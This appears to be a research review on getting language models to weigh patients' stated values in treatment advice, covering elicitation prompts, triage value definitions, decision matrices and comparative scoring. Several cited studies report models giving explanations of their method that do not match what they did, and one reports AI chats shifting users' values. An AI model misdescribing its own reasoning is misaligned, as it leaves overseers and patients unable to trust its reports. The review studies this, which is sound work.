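The Medicaid pilot's JSON template had no field for the list of values, so GPT-5.2 could have put the list before the JSON, in a new field, or in the reasoning field at the end. The pilot doesn't report which it did. Answers averaged 482 tokens with the instruction and 424 without it, so the list was probably a sentence or two long. The pilot's software read all 13 answers successfully, which would have been less likely with loose text before the JSON. This is only weak evidence that the list was inside the JSON, because the software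 had a fallback for imperfect replies.

GPT-5.2 is also unlikely to have listed the values in reasoning before its reply, since the pilot left its reasoning effort at the default of "none". The pilot's use of a temperature setting also suggests this. Reasoning models generally don't accept one, but GPT-5.2 does at its default effort, according to a table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

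For this setting, OpenAI advises developers to encourage the model to "think" or outline its steps before answering. The elicitation sentence follows that advice, but it produced no measured gain in sensitivity in the pilot. This result is only weak evidence about whether listing values first helps, because the list may never have appeared before the recommendation.

### Asking the model to rate its own defaults

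The pilot's self-report prompt had GPT-5.2 start with its own leanings instead of the patient's. The model rated its default aggressiveness, attention to cost and respect for autonomy from 1 to 5, and placed itself on a scale from 1 (longevity) to 5 (quality of life). In a fifth field, it described how the patient's values had shifted these defaults. In effect, the model filled in its own version of the "Values In the Model" label.

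Suppose the model gives itself a 2 on the last scale, meaning that its usual advice leans toward longevity, and the patient has said that quality of life comes first. Writing this down gives the model a stated reason to move away from its usual advice for this patient. The number could also keep the recommendation close to that advice.

Unlike the elicitation sentence, the self-report prompt had named fields, and it instructed the model to fill them in before the recommendation. But the original template, which came earlier in the same system prompt, put the recommendation first. Because the two instructions conflicted, GPT-5.2 may have added the new fields at the end. Sensitivity was slightly higher with this prompt, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

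The ratings could improve a recommendation even if they are inaccurate, since a wrong estimate of the default could still prompt the model to adjust, but a hospital that wants to use them as a label needs them to be accurate. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models' descriptions of themselves contain some information but are unreliable. In experiments by Shen and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, the values models professed only partly predicted their choices. In the pilot, the models almost always claimed that the patient's values had influenced them.

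Neither Shen nor Huang asked a model to rate its own clinical leanings, but the pilot's self-report prompt did. Basu intended it to test whether models report their tendencies consistently, but gives no result on that question. The data could be used to check, because GPT-5.2 rated its defaults 13 times for the same cardiology case, each time after reading a different patient statement or none. If the ratings reflect true defaults, they should be the same all 13 times. If the rating for longevity rose whenever the patient wanted a long life, the model was describing the patient's values instead of its own defaults.

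Agreement between the reported default and the control score would prove little, because the model rates itself in both. Comparing the model's ratings with its actual choices would be more informative. In the clinical-ethics audit by Chandak and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gave autonomy unusually little weight in its choices. If the model rated its respect for autonomy at 4 or 5, a label based on that rating would mislead patients about the leaning they might most want to know about.

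### Defining what a value means for the decision

A prompt can go further than a list and explain what a value means and how someone who holds it decides. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, developed this approach for medical triage, the decision about whom to treat first when there isn't enough help for everyone. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios about six attributes of a decision-maker:

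| Attribute | A person high in it | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when an exception looks sensible | 3 |
| Fairness | Ignores status, relationships and past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers a narrower range of outcomes | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours people who acted well or weren't to blame | 12 |
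| Utilitarianism | Tries to do the most good for the most people | 21 |

In one scenario, an ambulance worker has just loaded an armed robber when she learns that the shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for only one patient. Transporting the robber rates high on continuing care, and unloading him to take the clerk rates low.

For each attribute, Hu and colleagues wrote one prompt for a high level and one for a low level. The prompt for high continuing care tells the model to keep resources with patients already under treatment, even if switching might help more people. The model then writes its reasoning in one JSON field and its answer in the next. Hu and colleagues report that putting the reasoning first generally improved performance, but they give no figures for the difference.

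Each model received two scores, one for how often it chose the "high" option when told to be high in the attribute and one for how often it chose the "low" option when told to be low. A model that has no target or ignores the definition gives the same answers in both tests, so its two scores add up to 100% and average 50%. The average therefore directly measures whether the prompt changes the model's choices.

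| Model | Defined value: high / low | Average | With weighted votes: high / low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 58.3% / 38.6% | 48.5% | 46.5% / 48.9% | 47.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.0% / 64.2% | 68.6% | 80.5% / 84.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 68.9% / 54.8% | 61.9% | 75.0% / 75.4% | 75.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 79.6% / 76.1% | 77.9% | 83.0% / 86.4% | 84.7% |

For Llama-2-13B, changing the definition raised the share of "high" choices from about 24% to about 80%. Falcon-7B showed no gain, possibly because it handles system prompts differently. The other three models, all small models from 2023, showed a clear effect.

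The last two columns add a voting method called weighted self-consistency. The model answers five times with the target prompt and five times with the opposite prompt, at a temperature that lets answers vary. Each option's score is

$$S(o)=n_{\text{target}}(o)-n_{\text{opposite}}(o)$$

where $n$ counts the answers that chose option $o$. Suppose the target is low continuing care. The "low" prompt yields three votes for the robber and two for the clerk, and the "high" prompt yields five for the robber. The robber scores 3 − 5 = −2 and the clerk scores 2 − 0 = 2, so the method chooses the clerk even though most answers to the "low" prompt chose the robber. The subtraction removes the model's default preference for the robber. It also explains the gain in the table, since five votes from the target prompt alone did no better than a single answer.

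The method has a weakness that can't show up in this dataset. With two options and equal numbers of votes, reversing the target reverses the sign of every score, so the "high" and "low" decisions always differ unless there is a tie. They should always differ in these scenarios, but if two patients with opposite targets would both do best with the same treatment, a one-vote difference would be enough to give one of them the wrong treatment.

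### What the triage results can support

The triage task left the model little to infer. Each scenario tested one attribute and was meant to make the match between options and attributes obvious to people. A prompt about staying with current patients, followed by a choice between a current patient and a new one, nearly gives the answer. The prompt also tells the model to prioritize the attribute, so it addresses a strong default preference as well as a failure to infer which option fits the value. Hu and colleagues didn't compare the definition with a bare instruction such as "value continuity of care highly", so the results don't show which part of the prompt produced the effect.

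A value can be ambiguous even when it is defined. In another scenario, an experienced medic can treat three of six wounded soldiers and leave the other three to a novice, or the two can treat all six together. If the first plan gives three soldiers a 90% chance of survival and three a 10% chance, and the second gives all six a 50% chance, both save three people on average. The number of survivors varies less under the first plan, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 compared with 1.2, and the dataset accordingly labels that plan as risk-averse. Many people would call it the riskier plan because it leaves three soldiers with little hope. Similarly, a patient who asks for "the safest option" may mean the lowest chance of dying or the lowest chance of being harmed by treatment.

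Newer models gave similar results. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, ran definition prompts on the same triage scenarios, without the voting method. They also tried to make models answer opinion polls as if they belonged to one of six groups defined by region, education or income.

| Model | Triage, no target | Triage, defined value | Polls, no target | Polls, target group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
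| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 47.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% | 65.7% | 47.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.0% | 75.3% | 52.4% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.6% | 74.1% | 58.6% | 58.8% |

The 70-billion-parameter model did no better on triage than the 7-billion-parameter one, so size alone doesn't determine how well a model follows a defined value. Averages also hide large differences between attributes. On risk aversion, Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 50% while Qwen reached 87.5%. These scores come from eight scenarios, each tested at two levels, so a single decision changes a score by about six points.

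The poll results suggest that describing who a user is works less well than describing what the user wants. For people with incomes of $100,000 or more, the target prompt lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 70.0% to 56.4%. The two tasks differ in other ways, but a plausible explanation is that a model can infer little about a person's view on a given question from their income bracket, whereas a definition of continuing care bears directly on whether to unload the robber. For a patient, "she puts time at home ahead of extra months" should be more useful than "she is a 72-year-old on a low income".

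### People with moderate values

Most patients hold a value only to some degree. In *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) tested prompts for three fictional buyers of health insurance. Alex avoids all risk, Chad readily accepts it, and Brie is in the middle. In 1,000 test cases with four plans each, GPT-4 and GPT-5 had to pick the plan that suited each buyer, using weighted voting and prompts that defined the value. GPT-5 was right 89.5% of the time and GPT-4 89.2%. An older kind of AI program, which looks for similar cases among 5,000 training examples, also reached 89.2%.

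Mainali and colleagues report no accuracy for the models without a target. The overall figures are still good evidence that the prompts changed the choices, because a model that gave all three buyers the same plan could be right for only one of them wherever their correct plans all differed. The correct answers are less reliable, since they came from a neural network's estimates of how much risk tolerance each plan implied rather than from the choices of real buyers.

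The language models were nearly perfect for Alex and Chad, the two extremes, and clearly worse for Brie. If GPT-5 had been perfect for Alex and Chad, its average of 89.5% would imply 3 × 89.5 − 200 = 68.5% for Brie, and its true score for her was probably not much higher. Mainali and colleagues suggest that a moderate attitude like Brie's is hard to put into words without borrowing from the descriptions of the extremes.

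The voting method may also contribute to the gap. Brie's result subtracts the votes that plans receive from the prompts for Alex and Chad. If her own prompt gives the right plan three votes and another plan two, and Chad's prompt gives the right plan two votes, the right plan loses 1 to 2. Running Brie's prompt without the subtraction would show how much of the gap comes from the wording. A prompt could also replace the adjective with a trade-off, such as "would pay $40 more a month to cut the worst-case bill by $3,000, but not $100 more".

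### Asking for values the user hasn't stated

In decision analysis, eliciting a value means asking the person for it. The pilot's elicitation prompt only instructs the model to list preferences already in the text. The patient's statement is one sentence, so a complete list has one or two entries. An instruction to list "all" values may lead the model to add guesses based on her age or diagnosis. In the control condition, where the patient stated no preference, any entry would be a guess.

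Asking the user can supply information that the model can't get by listing values. The most useful question is one whose answer could change the choice. In the cancer example, the model could ask whether the woman would prefer about 18 months, most of them with heavy side effects, or about 10 months with few. Her answer would show which treatment suits her, and the model wouldn't need to know exactly how much a month with side effects is worth to her or hear her whole philosophy of life.

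A longer conversation may affect the values it is supposed to discover. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) recruited 200 US adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. After writing each piece of advice, participants completed a questionnaire about their own values. For the second dilemma, 150 of them first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models acted as a "thinking partner" and weren't allowed to recommend anything or argue for a value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma.

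The conversations moved people's priorities toward personal interests, such as achievement and independence, and away from social ones, such as tradition and care for others. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, the shift relative to the readers was 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These are small to medium effects of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from people rating achievement and power as more important, while their ratings of concern for others barely fell. How favourably participants rated a model did not significantly predict how much their values moved.

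By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference from the readers had nearly disappeared. About a third of that narrowing came from the readers' own priorities drifting in the same direction. The conversations also took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading, so extra thinking time could explain part of the shift. The experiment doesn't show that a chat would change a patient's decision, because Rahman and colleagues didn't score which way the advice leaned, and advising a stranger differs from choosing one's own treatment.

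There is reason to be careful about when a system records a user's values. If a patient discusses an operation with a model for ten minutes and then states her priorities, her answer may partly reflect the discussion, and that effect could fade before she has the operation. A system could record her values in her own words before the conversation, ask again afterwards and point out any difference. She might have changed her mind for good reasons, so the later answer isn't necessarily less authentic. For an important decision, asking again a day later would help tell a considered change from a temporary one.

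### A prompt that puts the list first

The following prompt corrects the problems of order and wording in the pilot's version:

```
You are helping a physician advise a patient. Reply with one JSON
object. Write the fields in exactly this order.

"stated_values": one entry for each preference the patient has stated.
  Leave the list empty if there are none. Each entry has:
    "quote": the patient's own words
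    "meaning": what a person with this preference would accept and
      refuse in this decision
    "supports": the option it favours, or "neither"
"questions": up to two questions about unstated preferences that
  could change the choice. Do not guess the answers.
"recommendation": the option you recommend, in one or two sentences.
"reasoning": two or three sentences.

Give the stated values enough weight to change the recommendation
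when the options are medically reasonable. If one option is better
whatever the patient prefers, recommend it and explain why.
```

The quotation makes invented preferences easy to spot, and the "meaning" field supplies the kind of definition that worked in the triage experiments. The model still writes this definition, so the physician should check it with the patient. The "supports" field shows whether the model drew the right inference from the value, so a tester doesn't have to ask about that in a separate session.

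A fair test would keep the model, the cases and the final paragraph of instructions the same and vary only what the model writes before and after the recommendation:

| Version | Before the recommendation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | Reasoning |
| List last | Nothing | Reasoning and list of values |
| Neutral text first | Summary of the medical facts, as long as the list | Reasoning |
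| List first | List of values | Reasoning |

If "list first" did better than "list last", the order would explain the difference. If it also did better than "neutral text first", that would show that the values matter, not just writing more before deciding. A fifth version without the "meaning" field would separate the effect of defining a value from that of listing it. The test should also run with reasoning switched on, because a model that already works through the patient's values before replying may gain nothing from a list.

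Each case needs two patients with opposite values and a third who states none, and each prompt needs several runs. A panel of clinicians should decide beforehand which cases call for different advice to the two patients with opposite values. The panel should then judge the recommendations without knowing which prompt produced them.

If the plain prompt gives both patients the right advice in 40% of the cases where their advice should differ, and the list raises this to 60%, a test needs about 95 such cases per prompt to detect the improvement with 80% power. That assumes each prompt gets its own set of cases. If all prompts share the same cases, the test usually needs fewer. The pilot tested each mitigation on one case. With 95 cases, three patients, four prompts and ten runs, the test would need 11,400 calls. At the prices on OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* reference page, with about 500 input and 600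 output tokens per call, the calls would cost roughly $100, far less than the clinicians' time.

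## Scoring options against weighted criteria

A prompt can also break a recommendation into numbers, which show how much each of the user's values counted. *Multi-criteria decision analysis* is a family of methods for doing this. The person deciding lists the options and the criteria that matter, scores every option on every criterion, and gives each criterion a weight. A weighted sum then combines the numbers:

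$$S_o=\sum_j w_j\,s_{oj}$$

Here $s_{oj}$ is the score of option $o$ on criterion $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. The option with the highest total wins. A table of the scores and weights is a *decision matrix*.

In the University of South Carolina's *Example Decision Matrix*, a group compares three software packages on cost, features, ease of use and customer support. Without weights, packages A and C tie at 16 points. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the criteria in that order, C beats A 45 to 36 because C scores best on the two criteria the group cares about most.

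The same arithmetic works for a patient choosing between an intensive treatment and a conservative one. In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 10 and higher is always better, so a high score on cost means a cheap treatment.

| Criterion | Intensive | Conservative | Weight if longevity comes first | Weight if quality of life comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity | 9 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
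| Quality of life | 4 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cost | 3 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the patient who puts longevity first, the intensive treatment gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.9 and the conservative one gets 6.2. For the patient who puts quality of life first, the totals are 5.4 and 7.1, so the recommendation switches to the conservative treatment even though the scores on each criterion stay the same.

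The table also shows where the recommendation changes. Suppose the weight on cost stays at 0.1 and the weight on longevity is $w$, which leaves $0.9-w$ for quality of life. The two totals are equal when

$$9w+4(0.9-w)+0.3=5w+8(0.9-w)+0.8$$

which gives $w=0.5125$, or about 0.51. Above that weight the intensive treatment wins, and below it the conservative one does.

### What a stated value says about the weights

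Patients rarely state their values as weights. "Quality of life matters more than length of life" gives only an order, but in this example the order is enough. Subtracting the conservative total from the intensive one leaves

$$4w_L-4w_Q-5w_C$$

where the letters stand for longevity, quality of life and cost. If quality of life has the larger weight, the result is negative whatever the weight on cost, so the conservative treatment wins for every set of weights that fits the sentence.

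If the patient instead says that longevity matters more than quality of life, that alone doesn't determine which treatment scores higher. The intensive treatment scores higher only if the weight on longevity exceeds the weight on quality of life by more than 1.25 times the weight on cost. A patient who puts longevity slightly ahead and also worries about money may still be better off with the conservative treatment. A program can find such cases by trying many sets of weights that fit what the patient said and checking whether the top-scoring treatment changes.

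Weights also depend on the range each scale covers. If 10 points of longevity stand for ten more years of life, they should get far more weight than if they stand for ten more weeks. Decision analysts therefore ask how much a person would value moving from the bottom to the top of one scale, compared with the same move on another. A model skips this step if it turns "very important" into 0.6 without establishing the scale's range.

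A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. That is wrong for a patient who refuses any treatment that would leave her bedridden. The program should remove the options that break this limit before adding up the scores.

### Who chooses the weights and who makes the choice

A system built on a language model can divide the work in three ways:

- **The model does everything.** It fills in the scores and weights and then chooses. In one version of *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026), a single prompt tells the model to pick three to five criteria, compare their importance and rank the options.
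- **The model fills in the table and code chooses.** *HugSelect* (2026), a tool for picking an AI model, works out criteria from the user's request, and a program then computes the weighted sums.
- **The user supplies the weights.** A treatment-choice app from the University of Waterloo asks the user for weights that add up to 1, and code ranks the treatments. The app also asks for the scores, which a language model could supply instead.

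Moving the choice to code and the weights to the user removes some failures but leaves others:

| Failure | Model does everything | Code chooses | User supplies weights and code chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice contradicts the table | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The weights are invented | Possible | Possible | Ruled out, though users can misjudge their own weights |
| The scores favour an option the model already prefers | Possible | Possible | Possible |
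| Overlapping criteria count the same thing twice | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The matrix prompt in the Medicaid pilot had GPT-5.2 score each treatment on several criteria. The gain was small and could easily be due to chance. Basu mentions no program that computed totals, so the model presumably chose the treatment itself. The published appendix omits the prompt's wording, so it is unclear where the weights came from and whether the model wrote the table before its recommendation.

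### When the choice doesn't follow from the table

A model can write down weighted totals of 5.4 and 7.1 for two treatments and still recommend the one with 5.4. If it writes the scores and weights but no totals, a reader may not notice the contradiction.

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, tested a similar task, in which a model combines many ratings into one recommendation and explains how. They generated 1,500 fictional groups of four people who had each rated 25, 50 or 75 items from 0 to 100. Four open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, recommended ten items to every group and described their procedure.

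The researchers compared each list with the lists that four simple rules would produce. One rule adds up all of an item's ratings. Another uses only the item's highest rating, so an item can rank high if just one person rates it highly. They measured similarity with NDCG, which is 1 when a list matches the rule's list exactly.

| Model | Similarity to adding ratings (25 / 50 / 75 items) | Similarity to highest single rating | Explanations that claim averaging |
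|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.73 / 0.69 | 21% / 41% / 74% |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.89 / 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.73 / 0.66 | 67% / 86% / 78% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.91 / 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.84 / 0.72 | 74% / 84% / 79% |
| Phi-4 | 0.91 / 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.91 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 97% / 99% / 94% |
| Random list | 0.67 / 0.52 / 0.41 | 0.66 / 0.52 / 0.42 | |

Adding and averaging produce the same ranking here because everyone rated every item, so an explanation that describes averaging is consistent with a list that resembles the adding rule's. The explanations failed to match the lists in other ways. Gemma's explanations usually described averaging, but with 25 and 50 items its lists were slightly closer to the highest-single-rating rule. With 25 items, 76% of Llama's explanations relied on an undefined notion of popularity, such as recommending "the most popular items". With 75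 items, 64% of Mistral's explanations described making the list diverse, although the items were anonymous labels with only ratings attached.

Phi's explanations were the clearest, but they don't describe what it did. 94% of Phi's explanations for 75 items described its method as averaging the ratings. A model that averaged them would score 1 on similarity to the adding rule, but Phi scored 0.81. It may have made mistakes while averaging, or it may have done something else.

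A treatment decision like the example above, with six scores, is much smaller than these tasks, where groups had 100 to 300 ratings. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, a companion study, accuracy began to fall only above 100 ratings, and asking for explanations did not affect it. Arithmetic errors should therefore be rare in a small decision matrix, especially with newer models. The more serious risk is that the model ignores the table and chooses on some other basis.

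There is some evidence that models don't always choose the outcome they value most. *Utility Engineering* (2025) posed open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether each model named the outcome to which it assigned the highest utility. The largest models did so a little over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when a museum has many paintings, and the models were not given a table of utilities. But a system that overrode the user's highest-scoring treatment in even a tenth of cases would be unacceptable.

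A model's stated reason may also name the wrong criterion. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fitted a statistical model to LLMs' choices and used it to infer which attribute mattered most in each choice. The statistical model's results matched the LLMs' choices more often than the attributes they named as decisive. Some of the mismatches over attributes were close calls, but a minority remained even when one attribute clearly dominated.

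*Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* tested four small open models on film recommendations and found that adding a film to a list reversed their preference between two films already on it in 30% to 59% of tests. The models were more consistent when comparing two films at a time, with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) in 5% to 13% of tests. A weighted sum with fixed scores and weights can't produce either inconsistency, because an option's total doesn't depend on the other options.

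All these failures of the final step can be fixed by having the model output the numbers and using a few lines of code to pick the winner. A physician can still overrule the result, but the disagreement will be visible.

### When the scores favour an answer

Code can't correct scores that the model chose to suit its preferred option. Suppose a patient's weights are 0.54 for longevity, 0.36 for quality of life and 0.10 for cost. With the scores above, the intensive treatment wins by 6.60 to 6.38. If the model lowers that treatment's quality-of-life score from 4 to 3, which looks just as plausible, the total drops to 6.24 and the conservative treatment wins.

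This can happen without any attempt to justify a conclusion. When people rate something on several criteria, their overall impression often affects every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 models that scored essays on several traits. After allowing for differences in overall quality and in how strict each judge was, the correlation between trait scores averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For trained human raters, it was near zero on one set of essays and about 0.26, similar to the models' average, on another. The models scored essays rather than treatments, but a favorable impression of a treatment could raise a model's scores on every criterion in the same way.

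Scoring each criterion in a separate call is one precaution against halo effects, where an overall impression influences the individual scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main runs, following the recommendation of earlier work. Separate calls take longer, and a model could still form the same overall impression each time it reads the case.

Models may also use too little of the scale. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) notes that LLM scores are often skewed and bunched near the middle. Suppose the model in the example gives the two treatments 6 and 7 for quality of life instead of 4 and 8. For the patient who puts quality of life first, the intensive treatment now wins by 6.6 to 6.5, because her weight of 0.6 multiplies a difference of only one point. Describing in the prompt what a 2, a 5 and an 8 mean should help.

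Overlapping criteria distort the result even if each score is right. Suppose the model adds "treatment burden" as a fourth criterion for the patient who puts longevity first, and gives it the same weight and scores as quality of life, which largely measures the same thing. After rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, the conservative treatment wins 6.6 to 6.2, although the patient's values haven't changed. *CritLens* (2026), a system for choosing products from reviews, has the model justify step by step that its criteria don't overlap, then lets a person review them.

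Some tables are inaccurate. In *One for All*, Wang, Zhang and Mu (2025) tested open and commercial models on three multi-criteria tasks and found that they matched the reference answers about 60% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to about 95%, but it isn't a prompting technique. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

### A check on the scores

To detect scores that shift to fit the patient, a tester can change only the patient's priorities and compare the resulting tables. The conservative treatment offers the same chance of a long life whether or not the patient wants one, so its longevity score should stay at 5. If the score falls when she asks for as much time as possible, her preference has been counted twice, once in the weights and once in the score. The recommendation then no longer rests on an unbiased estimate of what each treatment does, though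 it may still look responsive to her priorities.

The tester should repeat each version several times and look for differences larger than the variation among repeats. The check also needs criteria that describe outcomes rather than the patient's feelings about them. "Quality of life" depends partly on what the patient values, so if a woman says that being at home matters most to her, that is a reason to score a hospital-based treatment lower on it. "Days in hospital" and "days with nausea" avoid this problem because her preferences don't change the number of days.

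The simplest safeguard is to keep the patient's values out of the scoring call. The model can first read her statement and propose criteria. A second call then scores the options using the medical facts and the definitions of the criteria, but not her statement. Her priorities come in only when code applies the weights. The scoring call should still include any fact she mentions that affects what will happen, such as having nobody to drive her to appointments.

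### Few-shot comparative regression

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, tested a method they call few-shot comparative regression. The model scores the possible answers without seeing the user's values, and code then chooses one. The prompt includes examples ("few-shot"), and the model scores all the answers side by side ("comparative") by predicting numbers ("regression"). Some of these researchers had also worked on the triage experiments that defined values in the prompt.

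The researchers adapted two datasets with human labels. The Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC) pairs questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as whether to end a relationship amicably or burn all bridges, with chatbot replies. Three annotators judged each reply against moral rules of thumb, and the researchers turned these judgments into ratings for care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. HelpSteer2 contains prompts with two replies each, rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The tests used 336 MIC questions and 500 HelpSteer2 prompts.

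A *target* sets a desired level between 0 and 1 for one or more attributes, for example high care and low authority. The method then works as follows:

1. For each attribute, the model receives the question, all the replies, a definition of the attribute and five similar examples with scores.
2. It writes a sentence of reasoning about each reply and then scores the reply from 0 to 100. The researchers average five such runs and rescale the result to between 0 and 1.
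3. Code computes the Euclidean distance between each reply's scores and the target, and picks the closest reply.

For reply $r$ with predicted scores $\hat s_{rk}$ and a target with levels $t_k$, the distance is

$$d_r=\sqrt{\sum_k(\hat s_{rk}-t_k)^2}$$

If the target is 1 for care and 0 for authority, a reply scoring 0.8 and 0.6 has a distance of $\sqrt{0.04+0.36}=0.63$, and one scoring 0.6 and 0.1 has a distance of $\sqrt{0.16+0.01}=0.41$. Code therefore picks the second reply, even though it shows less care. The target isn't in the scoring prompt, so it can't influence the scores.

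The comparison method was to describe the target in words, such as "strongly demonstrates care", ask the model to choose a reply directly, and take the majority choice of five runs. A choice counted as correct if the chosen reply's human labels were the closest to the target. The averages below cover 50 targets for HelpSteer2 and 60 for MIC.

| Benchmark | Model | Target stated in the prompt | Scores and distance |
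|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.3-70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.2-3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| MIC | Llama-3.3-70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| MIC | Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |

Guessing on HelpSteer2 would be right 50% of the time, because each prompt has two replies and the researchers excluded ties. The 70-billion-parameter model was 18.4 points above chance with the scoring method (68.4%) and 7.2 points above with the stated target (57.2%). A method could match these results by choosing correctly on 37% and 14% of the prompts, respectively, and guessing on the rest. MIC questions have at least two replies, so chance there is 50% or a little lower, and even the better result is only about 9 points above it. Scoring clearly helped, but both methods often picked the wrong reply.

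The gain came partly from overcoming the models' defaults. With no target, the models tended toward replies that rated high on the attributes, as their training would suggest. The stated-target prompt worked less well when every attribute was supposed to be low, while the scoring method did about equally well at both extremes. Few users want an incorrect and incoherent answer, so this is more a stress test than a realistic request. But it suggests that code can apply an unusual preference where a model told about the preference would return to its usual choice.

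The stated-target prompt also worked less well with long lists of values. With small models and all five HelpSteer2 attributes in the target, its accuracy fell to chance, while the scoring method stayed above chance for any number of attributes. The same problem may arise when a patient mentions side effects, cost, family and independence in one message.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the method produced the improvement, because no version had the model score the replies and then make the choice itself. The scoring prompt also had examples that the main stated-target prompt lacked, though adding example choices to the stated-target prompt didn't help the smaller models. Scoring is also slower. On HelpSteer2, the 3-billion-parameter model took 380 seconds per prompt with scoring and 13 with the stated target. But once the scores exist, code can apply a new target without calling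 the model again, so the slowness matters less when many users face the same options.

Choosing the option closest to a target is often the wrong rule for a patient. It suits verbosity, where people want a certain amount, but nobody wants a treatment to extend life by only a certain amount. Suppose a patient's target is 0.3 for longevity and 1.0 for quality of life. Treatment A scores 0.9 and 0.8, and treatment B scores 0.3 and 0.7. A is better on both criteria, but B is closer to the target (0.30 away, against 0.63 for A). A weighted sum would pick A with any positive weights. Adams and colleagues also weight every attribute in the target equally and leave unequal weights to future work, so their results are of little help in representing a patient who cares about two things but cares more about one of them.

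### Where the weights come from

A model asked for weights will supply them even if the patient has stated no preference, in which case the weights reflect the model's default. Even a stated preference can fit different weights. If the patient says that quality of life matters more, the weights on longevity, quality of life and cost could be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, or 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

The numbers a model produces on a person's behalf may be inconsistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) gave models a description of a person's preferences and asked how much that person would pay for various items. If a model answers $300 for one item and $200 for another, it should also answer that the person would pay $100 to swap the second for the first. The paper found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers,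 so a weight taken from one such question could differ from a weight taken from another.

Simple choices seem to be more consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4% of its other choices on average. The choices reflected the models' own preferences rather than a user's, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that asking which criterion matters more is safer than asking for a number.

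*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) weights criteria for grading text by having a model compare them two at a time, in both orders. If the model's answer depends on the order, the two criteria are treated as equally important. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, an older method that several LLM systems have adopted, each comparison also includes a rating, from 1 to 9, of how much more important one criterion is than the other.

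Suppose a model rates quality of life as 3 times as important as longevity, and longevity as twice as important as cost. Quality of life should then be 6 times as important as cost. If the model answers 3 instead, the method finds the weights that best fit all three answers, here about 0.59 for quality of life, 0.25 for longevity and 0.16 for cost. It also computes a consistency ratio, here about 0.05. *CritLens* accepts ratios below 0.1, so these answers would pass despite the contradiction. Even perfectly consistent answers can misrepresent the patient, since the ratio only compares the model's answers with one another.

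Agreement among models has the same limitation. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes a procedure in which several LLM instances act as experts, and a program discards outliers and moves the remaining weights toward the group average, so the procedure itself produces the agreement. *Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (2025) tested its generated weights by showing an LLM those weights beside a manually altered set and asking which was more suitable. A preference for the generated weights could mean that the same defaults shaped both the weights and the judgment.

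A more promising use of a model is to translate the user's stated priorities into weights. LISTEN-U, another system described in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making*, puts these weights in a linear utility function and revises them step by step. The user can then check and correct the weights, which is harder to do with a paragraph of reasoning.

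Researchers can also infer a model's weights from its choices, as Chandak and colleagues did in their clinical-ethics audit. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 pairs of hotel rooms and had them choose one from each pair for a user. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and other features. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each model would pay for each feature. For example, if adding a harbour view affects a model's choices as much as cutting the price by HK$300, the view's implied value is HK$300.

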